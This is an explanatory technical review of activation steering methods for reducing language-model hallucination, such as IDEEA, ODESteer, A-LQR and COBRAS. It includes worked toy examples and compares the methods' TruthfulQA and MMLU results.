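An engineer first extracts the direction d from a probe, usually trained on 200 labelled prompts. The engineer then trains the sensing vectors on only ten prompts, which don't ask for the desired behaviour but are each paired with a completion that shows it. Training adjusts the sensing vectors to make those completions more likely and keeps the language model's weights frozen. When the model runs, each layer computes one dot product per token and adds the scaled direction.

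CLAS can use a negative strength, so it can handle the earlier example of crossed clusters. With c = (1, −1, 0) and d = (0, 1), it reproduces the edit that worked there. In a real test, CLAS shifted the sentiment of two fields in the same JSON reply in opposite directions, which a fixed strength can't do.

Two earlier methods also adapt the strength. CAST switches a fixed strength on or off at each layer, and DSAS scales the strength by a probe's output. In both, an engineer still has to find the overall strength by trial and error, while CLAS learns it directly. But nothing in CLAS's formula caps the strength, so an unusual activation could get a much larger push than any activation in the ten training examples did. Those examples also all show the desired behaviour, so CLAS can't learn from them when to leave an answer alone.

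### IDEEA: matching false clusters to true ones

A variable strength isn't enough when different errors need corrections along different lines. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, keep ITI's approach of steering the attention heads whose probes best separate true from false answers, but they fit several directions for each head:

1. Split the head's activations for true answers into two to six clusters, and those for false answers into the same number. The centre of each cluster is the average of its members.
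2. Pair each false cluster with a different true cluster. Each pair gives a direction, from the false centre to the true one.
3. Of all the possible ways to pair the clusters, keep the one whose directions agree most, as measured by the average cosine between them. Six clusters of each kind allow 720 pairings, few enough to check every one.

Suppose the false centres are (0, 0) and (0, 4), and the true ones are (3, 1) and (2, 6). Pairing them in that order gives the directions (3, 1) and (2, 2), and the cosine between them is 0.89. The other pairing gives (2, 6) and (3, −3), with a cosine of −0.45, so IDEEA keeps the first pairing.

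When the model runs, IDEEA uses each steered head's current activation to choose one direction for that head, by one of two rules. The nearest-cluster rule chooses the direction of the pair whose true or false centre is closest to the activation. The "min-perp" rule chooses the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the activation, so that the edit turns the activation as little as possible. For an activation at (0.5, 0.6), the closest centre is (0, 0), so the nearest-cluster rule chooses (3, 1). The min-perp rule chooses (2, 2), which points almost the same way as the activation.

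Both rules steer every activation. Even an activation already at the true centre (3, 1) moves in the direction (3, 1), away from where true answers lie. IDEEA's correction can vary between errors, but the method doesn't protect correct answers.

Step 3 also favours directions that resemble one another, which limits how far IDEEA departs from a single vector. It can't choose a pairing for the crossed clusters, because both possible pairings produce two exactly opposite directions. The min-perp rule can't choose between the two directions either, because their components at right angles to the activation are equally large. The one-to-one pairing seems to help in practice. When Wang and colleagues instead combined each activation's nearest true centre with its nearest false centre, TruthfulQA scores were lower than with the nearest-cluster rule on all six models.

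### Spectral editing: projecting instead of adding

Spectral editing of activations (SEA) multiplies activations by matrices that keep some directions and drop others, instead of adding a vector (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment*).

To fit the matrices, they record three activations for each example: h for the prompt alone, h⁺ for the prompt with a truthful answer, and h⁻ for the prompt with a hallucinated one. They then average over n examples:

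Ω⁺ = (1/n) Σ h(h⁺)ᵀ

Ω⁻ = (1/n) Σ h(h⁻)ᵀ

With the activations centred on zero, each matrix records how the prompt's activation varies together with the activation for one kind of answer. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, ranks directions by how strongly the two vary together. The projection P⁺ keeps the highest-ranked directions from Ω⁺, and P⁻ keeps the lowest-ranked ones from Ω⁻. When the model runs, SEA replaces a feed-forward network's output z with

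P⁺z + P⁻z

and then rescales each coordinate to its original overall size across the tokens. It does this for every token in a chosen number of final layers.

Before rescaling, adding the two projections doubles the output's component along any direction that both keep, removes it along any direction that both drop, and leaves it unchanged along any direction that only one keeps. If truthful and hallucinated answers varied with the prompt in exactly the same way, the sum would be almost identical to the original output, so the edit comes from differences between the two kinds of answer.

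SEA is designed to avoid shifting every activation by the same fixed vector. If an output has no component along a direction that SEA removes, removing that direction doesn't change the output. A projection also can't push an activation arbitrarily far, as a large α can. But it can't add a component that the activation lacks. SEA also applies the same projections to every question, so Wang and colleagues object that it can't map different groups of false activations to different groups of true ones.

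A second version passes the activation through a nonlinear function such as tanh, applies the projections, and then reverses the function. This version was also tried with the squared exponential, which gives z and −z the same value, so reversing it can't recover the sign.

### FineSteer: a gate and a mixture of directions

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, separate the decision to steer from the choice of direction. For the gate, they collect activations from questions that need steering, compute the mean μ, and find the main directions of variation, which form the columns of a matrix V. They score a new question's activation h by

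s(h) = ‖Vᵀ(h − μ)‖² / ‖h − μ‖²

which is the share of its squared distance from μ that lies along those directions. If V covers the first two of three coordinates and h − μ is (3, 1, 2), the score is 10/14, or 0.71. If h − μ is (1, 0, 3), the score is only 0.1. FineSteer steers fully when the score is above a threshold near the bottom of the training questions' range, and the strength falls quickly below it. When examples of ordinary questions are available, a logistic function fitted to both kinds can replace the threshold.

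For the direction, the researchers subtract the activation for an undesired answer from the activation for a preferred answer to the same question. They sort these differences into clusters, whose centres c₁, c₂ and so on serve as prototype corrections. IDEEA groups activations by where they lie, whereas FineSteer groups them by the change they need, so two distant errors that need the same correction can share a prototype. The steering vector is

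v(h) = Σ wⱼ(h)cⱼ + Uβ(h)

The weights wⱼ(h), which are positive and add up to one, come from an attention-like comparison of the question's activation with the prototypes. U holds the main directions of variation among the differences, and a small neural network β sets how much of each to add. Training adjusts the weights and the network so that v(h) comes as close as possible to the observed difference for each question. When the model runs, FineSteer computes the gate and the vector from the prompt, multiplies them by each other and by a chosen strength, and adds the result to the activations of all tokens.

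This edit has the B a(h) form, except that the directions don't have to be at right angles to each other. The attention weights and the neural network make the edit's direction a nonlinear function of the activation, but each edit still moves the activation in a straight line.

FineSteer targets two weaknesses of a fixed vector: it has only one direction, and it affects unrelated questions. But FineSteer's gate scores a question by how closely it resembles the training questions, not by whether the model is about to answer it wrongly. The steering vector has a similar limit, because the network that produces it is trained on squared error and so learns to predict the average correction for similar questions. That average can't include a fact specific to one question, such as a person's birthday.

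### Choosing heads for each question

ITI steers the same 48 heads for every question. QRAE, introduced in *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), selects both the heads and the vectors separately for each question.

Each training question has several true and several false answers. For each question and head, the researchers measure how well the activations for the two kinds of answer separate:

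separation = ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖² / (σ⁺ + σ⁻)

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean activations and σ⁺ and σ⁻ the variances. A head with a squared distance of 4 between the means and variances of 1 and 1 scores 2. A head with a squared distance of 9 but variances of 4 and 5 scores only 1. A new question comes without reference answers, so a small network learns to predict this score from the head's activation. QRAE then steers the 48 heads with the highest predicted scores, and steers higher-scoring heads more strongly.

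A second network adjusts the head's ordinary difference-of-means vector to suit the current activation. Training compares the probability the language model gives each answer under the adjusted vector with its probability under the ordinary one. The adjustment should favour true answers over false ones, and the best answer over other true ones.

QRAE has an advantage over FineSteer because it trains on answer probabilities, while FineSteer learns to reproduce differences between activations. Galeone and colleagues found that a direction can separate two groups almost perfectly without controlling what the model writes. QRAE still chooses its heads by separation, so only its training avoids this problem. Its second network trains on activations from questions followed by a known answer, but it has to steer new questions before the model has written an answer. QRAE also has no gate, so it always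 edits 48 heads.

### Feedback across layers

Steering at several layers creates a further problem, because each edit changes the activations that later edits start from. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in IDEEA, whose clusters describe unsteered activations and may not fit once an earlier layer has been edited. Skifstad and colleagues found that layers respond almost linearly to small changes, and they use this finding to plan for such effects. Their method, A-LQR, adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool from control engineering.

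At each layer k, a difference of means gives a direction vₖ of length one and a gap μₖ between the two groups. The engineer picks one number λ, and the target position along vₖ is λμₖ. The objective is to keep activations close to their targets at every layer while making the edits as small as possible:

minimise Σ (eₖᵀQₖeₖ + uₖᵀRₖuₖ)

Here eₖ is the deviation from the target at layer k, uₖ is the edit, and the matrices Qₖ and Rₖ set how heavily to penalise each. To predict how a deviation will carry over to the next layer, the method uses

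eₖ₊₁ ≈ Aₖeₖ + uₖ

where Aₖ is the layer's Jacobian, computed at the average activation for the desired behaviour. Working backwards from the last layer gives a matrix Kₖ for each layer, and the edit is

uₖ = (λμₖ − vₖ·h) Kₖvₖ

The prediction lets the method adjust the size of its edit. For example, suppose an activation is a single number 4 below its target, one layer remains, and the penalties for deviations and edits are equal. If the layer multiplies deviations by A, the best edit is 2A. When the layer shrinks deviations to a fifth (A = 0.2), the best edit is only 0.4 because the layer removes most of the error. When it doubles them (A = 2), the best edit is 4. A fixed vector would add the same amount in both cases.

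The engineer computes the matrices Kₖ once and reuses them for every prompt. While the model runs, A-LQR measures the current token's position along vₖ at each layer and scales the edit accordingly. The edit's direction at each layer, Kₖvₖ, never changes, so for a single property A-LQR is a variable-strength method with one direction per layer. It can also steer several properties toward their targets at once.

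A-LQR is designed to limit overshooting and the build-up of edits across layers. Its edit shrinks to zero as the activation reaches the target and reverses if the activation goes past it. A-LQR is more likely than Herbster and colleagues' conditional edits to disturb a correct answer whose activation lies beyond the target, because those edits leave every activation above the threshold unchanged. The error in the linear prediction can also grow with the square of the deviation, so the prediction is least reliable for large edits. Measuring the activation again at each layer corrects some of that error.

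## How do nonlinear steering methods work?

A steering method is nonlinear when the direction of its edit depends on the activation in a way that adding a vector or applying a linear map cannot reproduce. Some methods follow the gradient of a nonlinear scoring function. Others convert the activation to different coordinates, add a vector there, and convert it back. A third group moves activations across a sphere.

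A method called "nonlinear" may still make a linear edit. NL-ITI, a 2024 variant of ITI, uses small neural networks instead of linear probes to rank the attention heads. It then adds a fixed vector to each selected head, just as ITI does, so it needs no more compute than ITI when the model runs.

This combination could fail on the earlier example of crossed clusters, where true statements lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and false ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A neural network can separate the two groups perfectly, so NL-ITI would rank a head with this pattern highly. But the difference between the group means is zero, or mostly noise in real data, and ITI's scaling would turn that noise into a full-sized shift in a nearly random direction.

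### K-Steering: following a classifier's gradient

The gradient of a score points in the direction that increases the score fastest. For a linear probe, w·h + b, the gradient is w at every activation, which gives an ordinary steering vector. For a neural network, the gradient depends on the activation.

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, use this property in a method called K-Steering. They train one nonlinear classifier to recognise several properties from the activations. While the language model runs, they push each activation along the classifier's gradient. In its simplest form, the edit is

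h′ = h + α∇s(h)

where s(h) is the classifier's score for the properties the engineer wants, minus its score for any to avoid. The engineer can choose a new combination of properties without retraining anything. Each gradient step requires a forward and a backward pass through the classifier, which is small compared with the language model.

The classifier is trained only on activations from real text, so its gradient may be meaningless for other activations. As with linear probes, steering can also raise the classifier's score without changing what the language model writes.

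### ODESteer: many small steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESTEER*, also follow a gradient, but they take several small steps and recompute the direction after each one. Their score is the log-density ratio,

s(h) = log [p₊(h) / p₋(h)]

where p₊ and p₋ measure how common an activation is among true and false answers. The score is positive where true answers are more common.

Linear steering is a special case. If both groups form round bell curves of variance one, with means μ₊ and μ₋, then

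s(h) = −½‖h − μ₊‖² + ½‖h − μ₋‖²

and the gradient is μ₊ − μ₋ everywhere. This is the difference of means that CAA uses. Since the direction never changes, ten small steps end in the same place as one large step.

With a curved score, the number of steps matters. ODESteer treats the edit as the solution of a differential equation,

dh/dt = ∇s(h) / ‖∇s(h)‖

where t measures how far the activation has moved. Adding a vector once amounts to solving this equation with a single step of Euler's method, which follows the current direction for a fixed distance. ODESteer takes ten steps.

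For the crossed clusters, a suitable score for an activation (x, y) is xy, which is positive at both true clusters and negative at both false ones. Its gradient is (y, x). The table shows an activation that starts at (1, −0.5) and has half the gradient added to it at each step.

| Step | Activation | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, −0.5) | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 |
| 1 | (0.75, 0) | (0, 0.75) | 0 |
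| 2 | (0.75, 0.375) | (0.375, 0.75) | 0.28 |
| 3 | (0.9375, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.9375) | 0.70 |

The path bends towards the true cluster at (1, 1). A single step three times as large would have followed the first gradient to (0.25, 1), where the score is only 0.25. From (−1, 0.5), the same rule leads to the other true cluster, so one score can produce opposite corrections, which no fixed vector can do.

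Other starting points do less well.

| Start | After three steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −1) | (−0.75, −0.94) | Near the true cluster for negated statements |
| (1, −1) | (0.125, −0.125) | Still on the false side |
| (1, 1) | (3.375, 3.375) | Far beyond the true cluster it started in |

The activation that starts at (0.5, −1) reaches the true side by changing the sign of its first number, which turns an affirmative statement into a negated one. Nothing in the score prevents this, because both true clusters score equally well.

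The activation at (1, −1), the centre of a false cluster, moves towards the origin. Its score rises at every step, from −1 to −0.25 to −0.06, but never becomes positive. Zhao and colleagues cite a theorem that an activation will eventually reach the true region if its score keeps rising everywhere. The theorem doesn't apply here because the gradient is zero at the origin. An activation at (1, −0.99) does reach the true side on the fifth step, but by then it is at about (0.07, 0.01), far from any normal activation.

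The real method limits runaway growth in two ways that this example doesn't. It scales each activation to length one before scoring it, so making an activation longer doesn't raise its score. It also scales each gradient to length one, so the ten steps always cover the same total distance, T.

To fit the score, Zhao and colleagues train a logistic regression on products of pairs of coordinates. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers and therefore more than 8 million such products, so they use 8,000 random features that approximate the full set. These features measure the similarity of two activations a and b as

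(0.1 a·b + 1)² = 1 + 0.2 a·b + 0.01 (a·b)²

In ODESteer, the squared term is at most a twentieth the size of the linear term for activations of length one. If the regression penalises large weights, as the software ODESteer uses does by default, it will favour a nearly linear score unless the data strongly support a curved one. ODESteer may therefore be less nonlinear in practice than its equation suggests.

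ODESteer slows generation only slightly. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the model generated 115 tokens per second both without steering and with CAA, 107 with ODESteer, and 100 with RE-Control, which follows the gradient of a neural network trained to predict a reward model's ratings.

ODESteer's main weakness is that it has no gate, so it moves activations behind correct answers the same distance T as those behind wrong ones. Engineers must also tune T for each model, typically to 3–4 for Mistral-7B and 20–23 for Falcon-7B, and the text can deteriorate if T is too large. Finally, ODESteer fits its score on the last token of complete answers but steers every token as the model writes, so the score may not suit activations partway through an answer.

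### Curveball: a straight move in curved coordinates

Raval and colleagues' Curveball steering adds a vector in a different set of coordinates, where a straight move corresponds to a curved one among the original activations. It finds these coordinates with kernel principal component analysis, which adds products of the original coordinates before looking for the main directions of variation. It doesn't have to compute those products, because it needs only the similarity between pairs of activations,

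k(h, hᵢ) = (h·hᵢ + c)ᵖ

where hᵢ is a training activation, c is a constant and p is usually 2 or 3. Comparing a new activation with all the training activations gives its position φ(h) in about 20 new coordinates.

Raval and colleagues then compute the difference between the two groups' means in these coordinates and scale it to length one, which gives a direction z. To steer an activation, they find φ(h), add αz and convert the result back. If R is the function that converts back, the complete edit is

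h′ = h + R(φ(h) + αz) − R(φ(h))

Subtracting R(φ(h)) preserves the part of the activation that the 20 coordinates leave out. Without the subtraction, the conversion would delete that part even when α is zero.

Converting back is the hard part because most points in the new coordinates don't correspond to any activation. Raval and colleagues describe two approximations. The first averages the training activations, giving the most weight to those closest to the target. The second, kernel ridge regression, fits a smooth function from the new coordinates to the activations. They report using the regression for language models, although they call the weighted average more stable.

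This example uses the crossed clusters and an average that includes only the nearest ones. With p = 2 and c = 1, the new coordinates are (x, y, xy), apart from a common scale. The groups' means differ only in the third coordinate, which is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, so the edit adds 2 to that coordinate.

- An activation at (1, −0.5) has the coordinates (1, −0.5, −0.5), and the edit changes them to (1, −0.5, 1.5). The nearest cluster is the true one at (1, 1). After the correction for the part left out, the activation ends at (1, 1.5), which is on the true side.
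- An activation at (1, 1) stays where it is, because its own cluster is still the nearest. The average can't produce a point outside the range of the training activations, so it prevents the overshoot in the ODESteer example.
- An activation at (1, −1) gets the target (1, −1, 1). No activation has these coordinates, since 1 times −1 isn't 1. Three clusters are equally close, and their average is (0.33, −0.33), still on the false side. Adding 4 instead of 2 moves the activation to the origin.

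Curveball also moves some activations further than others, even though α is fixed. Ideally, activations that start further from the desired answer would move further. Raval and colleagues checked this by comparing the size of each edit with the activation's initial distance from the matching desired activation. The rank correlation was 0.54 for self-awareness, 0.43 for power-seeking and close to zero for humour. For willingness to accept correction it was −0.42, meaning that Curveball tended to make larger edits to activations that were already closer to the desired ones.

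For each token, Curveball compares the activation with up to about 2,000 training activations and then converts the result back. This takes far more computation than adding a vector, but much less than running the language model. A more serious limitation is that kernel principal component analysis selects the coordinates along which activations vary most, without using the labels. If true and false answers differ mainly in a low-variance coordinate, the method may leave out the coordinate it needs to steer.

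### INNSteer: coordinates with an exact way back

Nguyen and Le (2026), in *Beyond Linear Activation Steering*, avoid the approximate conversion by learning coordinates that they can reverse exactly. Their method, INNSteer, trains a small invertible neural network φ on activations from the different classes. The network maps the activations to a space where adding a vector should work better, and the edit is

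h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αv)

A common way to make a network invertible is to leave one part of the vector unchanged and use it to shift the other part. For example, φ could map (x, y) to (x, y − x²). To reverse this, the network adds x² back, which it can always do because x hasn't changed.

If normal activations lie on the curve y = x², this φ flattens the curve into a straight line. Adding (1, 0) in the new coordinates then shifts each point on the curve differently in the original coordinates.

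| Activation | In new coordinates | After adding (1, 0) | Mapped back | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 4) | (1, 3) |
| (1, 1.2) | (1, 0.2) | (2, 0.2) | (2, 4.2) | (1, 3) |

Every activation that starts on the curve stays on it. The last activation starts 0.2 above the curve and stays at that distance, without the separate correction that Curveball needs.

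An exact inverse doesn't guarantee a sensible edit. At (10, 100), the same vector would change the activation by (1, 21), and nothing ensures that so large a change is appropriate if that point is far from the training examples. The formula also has no gate to protect correct answers. The software has to run the small network forwards and then in reverse at each steered token.

### Angular Steering: rotating instead of adding

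Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, argue that steering should preserve the activation's length. Transformers rescale activations before each layer processes them, so the next layer responds mainly to the activation's direction. Suppose an activation has length 10 and we add a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The result has length 14.1, and after rescaling, the next layer's input is almost the same as if we had rotated the activation by 45 degrees. But the longer vector stays in the residual stream, so anything later layers add has only about 71% of its usual influence on the direction. Rotation avoids this side effect because it keeps the length at 10.

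Angular Steering rotates activations within a plane that contains the fitted direction and a second direction at right angles to it. The method turns the part of the activation in this plane to a target angle and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if the part in the plane is (3, 4), it has length 5. A target angle of 0 degrees changes it to (5, 0), and 90 degrees changes it to (0, 5).

The engineer has to fit the plane and choose an angle. The method then needs only two dot products and a small vector update at each token. An activation already at the target angle doesn't change, so the edit can't overshoot the way adding a fixed vector does.

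The rotation also erases information. Activations with parts (3, 4) and (4, −3) both end at (5, 0), so later layers can no longer distinguish them within that plane. If the crossed clusters lay in the plane and the target angle were 45 degrees, all four would end at (1, 1). False statements would move to the cluster for true affirmative statements, but so would true negated statements.

### COBRAS: attraction, repulsion and a gate

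COBRAS, introduced by Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, also preserves the activation's length but lets the direction of the rotation vary. It treats activations as points on a sphere, which is a reasonable approximation because the standard deviation of activation lengths within a layer was about 2.5% to 7.3% of the average in the paper's four main models.

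COBRAS keeps the training activations for true and false answers and uses them to steer each new token. From the current activation x, it computes

v(x) = Σ wᵢ⁺(x) logₓ(hᵢ⁺) − Σ wⱼ⁻(x) logₓ(hⱼ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ and hⱼ⁻ are the true and false training activations. The term logₓ(h) is an arrow that starts at x and points along the sphere towards h, with a length equal to the distance. The first sum is therefore a weighted average pull towards the true examples, and the second is subtracted to push the activation away from the false ones. The weights in each sum add up to one.

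Part of each weight comes from a Schrödinger bridge, which is the most likely way for randomly drifting points to get from one distribution to another. To estimate it, Dalili and colleagues make a table with a row for each false example and a column for each true one. Each entry starts out higher when its two examples are closer together. A standard algorithm then rescales the rows and columns in turn until all the rows have the same total and all the columns have the same total. COBRAS combines the scaling factors with each example's distance from the current activation to get the weights.

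If all the weights were equal and the space were flat, COBRAS would be linear steering. The average vector from x to the true examples would be μ₊ − x, the average vector to the false ones would be μ₋ − x, and subtracting them would leave the difference of means, μ₊ − μ₋. COBRAS is therefore nonlinear because its weights are unequal and the sphere is curved.

The weights depend only weakly on the current activation. The default setting measures closeness relative to the distance of the furthest example in each group, and even that example gets 61% as much closeness weight as one exactly at the activation. When Dalili and colleagues used equal weights instead, truth × info on TruthfulQA fell by less than a point.

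Small differences in weight can matter when the averages coincide. In a two-dimensional version of the crossed clusters, equal weights give no push at (1, −0.5), while the default closeness weights, without the bridge, give a push of (−0.12, 0.35), mostly towards the true cluster at (1, 1). COBRAS scales v to length one before each step, so even this small vector can set the direction of a full-sized edit.

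The size of the edit depends on how well the activation aligns with the difference of means. With c as the cosine between the two, the strength is multiplied by

1 / (1 + e^(40c))

at the default setting. This gives 0.98 when c is −0.1, 0.5 when it is zero, and 0.02 when it is 0.1. COBRAS therefore hardly moves activations that already point slightly towards the true side. But this rule relies on a single direction. With crossed clusters, the difference of means would be mostly noise, so the rule could switch off an edit that the attraction and repulsion had aimed correctly.

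COBRAS also has a support gate, which reduces steering on prompts that don't resemble the training examples. It scores the last token of the prompt by its closeness to both the true and the false examples, then compares the score with those of reference prompts from TruthfulQA. If r is the share of reference prompts that were more familiar, the gate multiplies the strength by

g = min{1, (1 − r) / (1 − p)}

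With p = 0.7, a prompt gets full steering if at most 70% of the reference prompts are more familiar than it is, half-strength steering if 85% are, and none if all are. COBRAS uses the same g for the whole answer.

Without this gate, COBRAS fitted on TruthfulQA cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 49% to about 1%. The gate prevents this damage by weakening the edit, whose average strength fell to 7% of its full value on the mathematics problems and to zero on MMLU. Both tests put solved examples in the prompt, so the gate may have been responding partly to this format. It also reduced the strength to 50% on Natural Questions and 31% on TriviaQA.

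COBRAS's gate, like FineSteer's, depends on how familiar a question looks rather than how likely an error is. This makes COBRAS safer on unfamiliar questions but less able to correct errors there. Dalili and colleagues show that a simpler gate, based on the distance to nearby false examples, can also be added to other steering methods.

COBRAS takes longer to run than the other methods in this group with published timings, except those that use larger neural networks. With about 3,000 stored activations and ten steps per token, it increased generation time by 32%. Using a quarter of the examples and two steps reduced the increase to 7%. The table of distances also grows quickly, taking up 37 gigabytes with 100,000 examples of each kind.

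### Flow matching

Flow matching trains a neural network to supply the direction at each point on the way from one distribution to another. In its basic form, the training data are pairs of starting and target activations, h₀ and h₁. The network sees a random point on the straight line between them,

hₜ = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

and learns to predict the direction of travel, h₁ − h₀. To steer a new activation, the software repeatedly asks the network for a direction and takes a step. UniSteer (2026) applies flow matching to activations. Jin, Deng and colleagues, in *Beyond Steering Vector*, introduce a related method called FLAS, which they designed to avoid the usual restriction to one fixed step that is the same at every token.

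Flow matching doesn't require a formula for the score or the shape of the space, but it depends heavily on how the engineer pairs the examples. Suppose that, of the false activations at (1, −1), half are paired with targets at (1, 1) and half with targets at (−1, −1). A network trained on squared error learns the average of the two required directions, (0, 2) and (−2, 0). That average is (−1, 1), which points towards the origin, as ODESteer's gradient did. Pairing each false answer with a true answer to the same question should reduce this problem.

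Running a network at every token can also slow generation. TruthFlow, an earlier method, uses a flow to generate a separate steering vector for each activation. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it cut Llama-3.1-8B's speed from 115 to 62 tokens per second.

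## Do the newer methods reduce hallucination more than a fixed direction does?

The newer methods usually beat a fixed direction on TruthfulQA, but often beat a well-tuned one by only a few points. Much of the improvement seems to come from varying the strength of the edit, or from getting a model to answer informatively, rather than from following a curved path. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, so these results provide very little evidence about whether the methods reduce invented facts.

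The papers that introduced A-LQR, IDEEA and COBRAS contain the most detailed comparisons. All three used the same two judges, Llama 2 7B models fine-tuned to grade TruthfulQA answers for truthfulness and informativeness, so any systematic error in the judges' grading would affect every result.

### A-LQR against a nonlinear method

Skifstad and colleagues tested A-LQR on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They compared it with ITI, simple addition of one vector, and the nonlinear method ODESteer. They also built a simpler controller, S-PID. Like A-LQR, it measures each activation and adjusts its push towards a target, but it doesn't predict how later layers will change the edit. The table shows truth × info, the product of the two average rates.

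| Model | Unsteered | ITI | Simple addition | ODESteer | S-PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.2 | 45.8 | 33.3 | 51.3 | 58.1 | 58.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 | 47.5 | 59.0 | 63.5 | 58.3 | 67.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 41.6 | 43.9 | 48.6 | 60.0 | 52.1 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 | 53.2 | 59.1 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.5 | 40.1 | 49.1 | 58.9 | 60.2 | 63.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 | 57.0 | 55.9 | 71.6 | 61.5 | 76.3 |
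| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3 | 53.2 | – | – | 78.5 | 84.7 |

A-LQR scored higher than ODESteer on all six models tested with both, although its lead on Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3-8B was within the variation between runs. A-LQR always edits a given layer in the same direction, so a method doesn't need a nonlinear direction to score well on this test.

S-PID did about as well as A-LQR on the two Llama models and beat ODESteer on three of six models. Measuring the activation and adjusting the push can therefore produce much of the gain. Predicting the effect on later layers added 6 to 15 points on the Qwen models.

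Simple addition was a weak baseline here, partly because it lowered MMLU scores so much. Gemma-2-2B's score fell from 51.9% to 35.3%, and the four larger models tested with simple addition lost 15 to 19 points each. A gentler edit might have given a better balance between truth × info and MMLU. A-LQR didn't lower MMLU on the Llama models, but it lowered it by about 7 points on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, where truth × info rose most. ODESteer lowered MMLU by less than a point on the 14-billion-parameter model.

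The researchers fitted their directions on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and tested on the open-ended version, which has the same questions. They describe no held-out set, so the scores may overstate how well the methods would handle new misconceptions. This overlap should help flexible methods such as ODESteer most, so it probably doesn't explain A-LQR's lead. Two other baselines each have exactly the same truthfulness scores on Llama-3-8B as on Gemma-2-2B, so the results also contain at least one copying error.

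A-LQR is also slower. On one graphics card, Llama-3-8B generated about 47 tokens per second unsteered, 48 with simple addition, 41 with ODESteer and 34 with A-LQR.

### How far ahead is ODESteer?

Zhao and colleagues report that ODESteer improved TruthfulQA results by 5.7% over the best methods that edit in one step. Dalili and colleagues later reran ODESteer on the same four models while testing COBRAS. They split the questions in two, fitted each method on one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. They scored each method by the share of its answers that were both truthful and informative. SphericalSteer, one of their baselines, rotates activations towards a single direction.

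| Model | Unsteered | ITI | CAA | ODESteer | SphericalSteer | COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.1% | 32.8% | 37.9% | 32.1% | 37.7% | 40.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.9% | 47.3% | 63.2% | 65.2% | 60.8% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0% | 53.6% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 63.5% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8% | 65.0% | 67.7% | 69.2% | 61.4% | 69.7% |

ODESteer beat CAA's fixed vector by 1.5 to 2 points on three models but did worse by nearly 6 points on Falcon, so the two methods were practically equal on average. But in the A-LQR experiments, ODESteer beat simple addition by an average of about 10 points.

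The studies differ in both their models and the quality of their fixed vectors. CAA lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by only 1.8 points, while simple addition lowered the score of the similar Llama-3-8B by 18 points. ODESteer's lead on these two models was 1.5 points in one study and 3.2 in the other. A large lead over a fixed vector may therefore mean only that the fixed vector was badly tuned.

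COBRAS had the highest average on every model, 2 to 7 points above CAA. Only its lead on Llama was large compared with the variation between runs. On Falcon, Linear-AcT, which applies a linear map to the activations, scored 40.0%, almost the same as COBRAS.

### Choosing among several directions

Comparing IDEEA with ITI is a cleaner test of whether several directions are better than one, because the two methods otherwise work much alike. Wang and colleagues tried the same numbers of heads and the same strengths for both methods, on six instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted directions on half of TruthfulQA and ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half, choosing settings on 80% of those questions and scoring the remaining 20% in each fold.

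The main result is each model's percentage gain over its own unsteered score, averaged across models. IDEEA's better variant, min-perp, gained 34.2%, and its nearest-cluster variant gained 28.5%. Steering with sparse-autoencoder features did worst, lowering scores by an average of 15.7% on the three models that had them.

| Method | Truthful | Informative | Both | Average relative gain | Same, without Gemma 2 2B |
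|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 87.1% | 72.8% | 60.1% | – | – |
| CAA | 87.5% | 78.5% | 66.1% | 10.8% | 12% |
| ITI | 90.4% | 75.9% | 66.4% | 16.2% | 6% |
| Spectral editing | 89.5% | 81.0% | 70.7% | 17.4% | 21% |
| IDEEA, min-perp | 90.4% | 84.5% | 75.2% | 34.2% | 20% |

Gemma 2 2B has a large influence on the relative gains because its initial score was only 27.9%. Min-perp raised it to 57.2%, which accounts for about half of the 34.2% relative gain. Spectral editing, which applies the same projections to every question, does slightly better than IDEEA when Gemma 2 2B is excluded.

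Min-perp beat ITI by about 9 percentage points on average. It did better on four models and slightly worse on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Its average lead was only about 4 points over the better fixed method for each model, ITI or CAA.

ITI and min-perp made the models equally truthful. IDEEA's only advantage over ITI is that more of its answers were informative. This helps users, but it doesn't mean the models said fewer false things.

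### Refusals and other uninformative answers

Wang and colleagues attribute ITI's poor result on Llama 2 7B to a "refusal trap", in which steering pushes the model towards replies such as "I have no comment". They write that ITI raises the refusal rate to 31%, but their table shows that the rate fell.

| Llama 2 7B | Uninformative answers | Refusals | Uninformative but not refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
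| Unsteered | 37.0% | 36.5% | 0.5% |
| ITI | 45.1% | 30.6% | 14.5% |
| CAA | 17.0% | 15.4% | 1.6% |
| Spectral editing | 10.9% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| IDEEA, min-perp | 15.2% | 8.1% | 7.1% |

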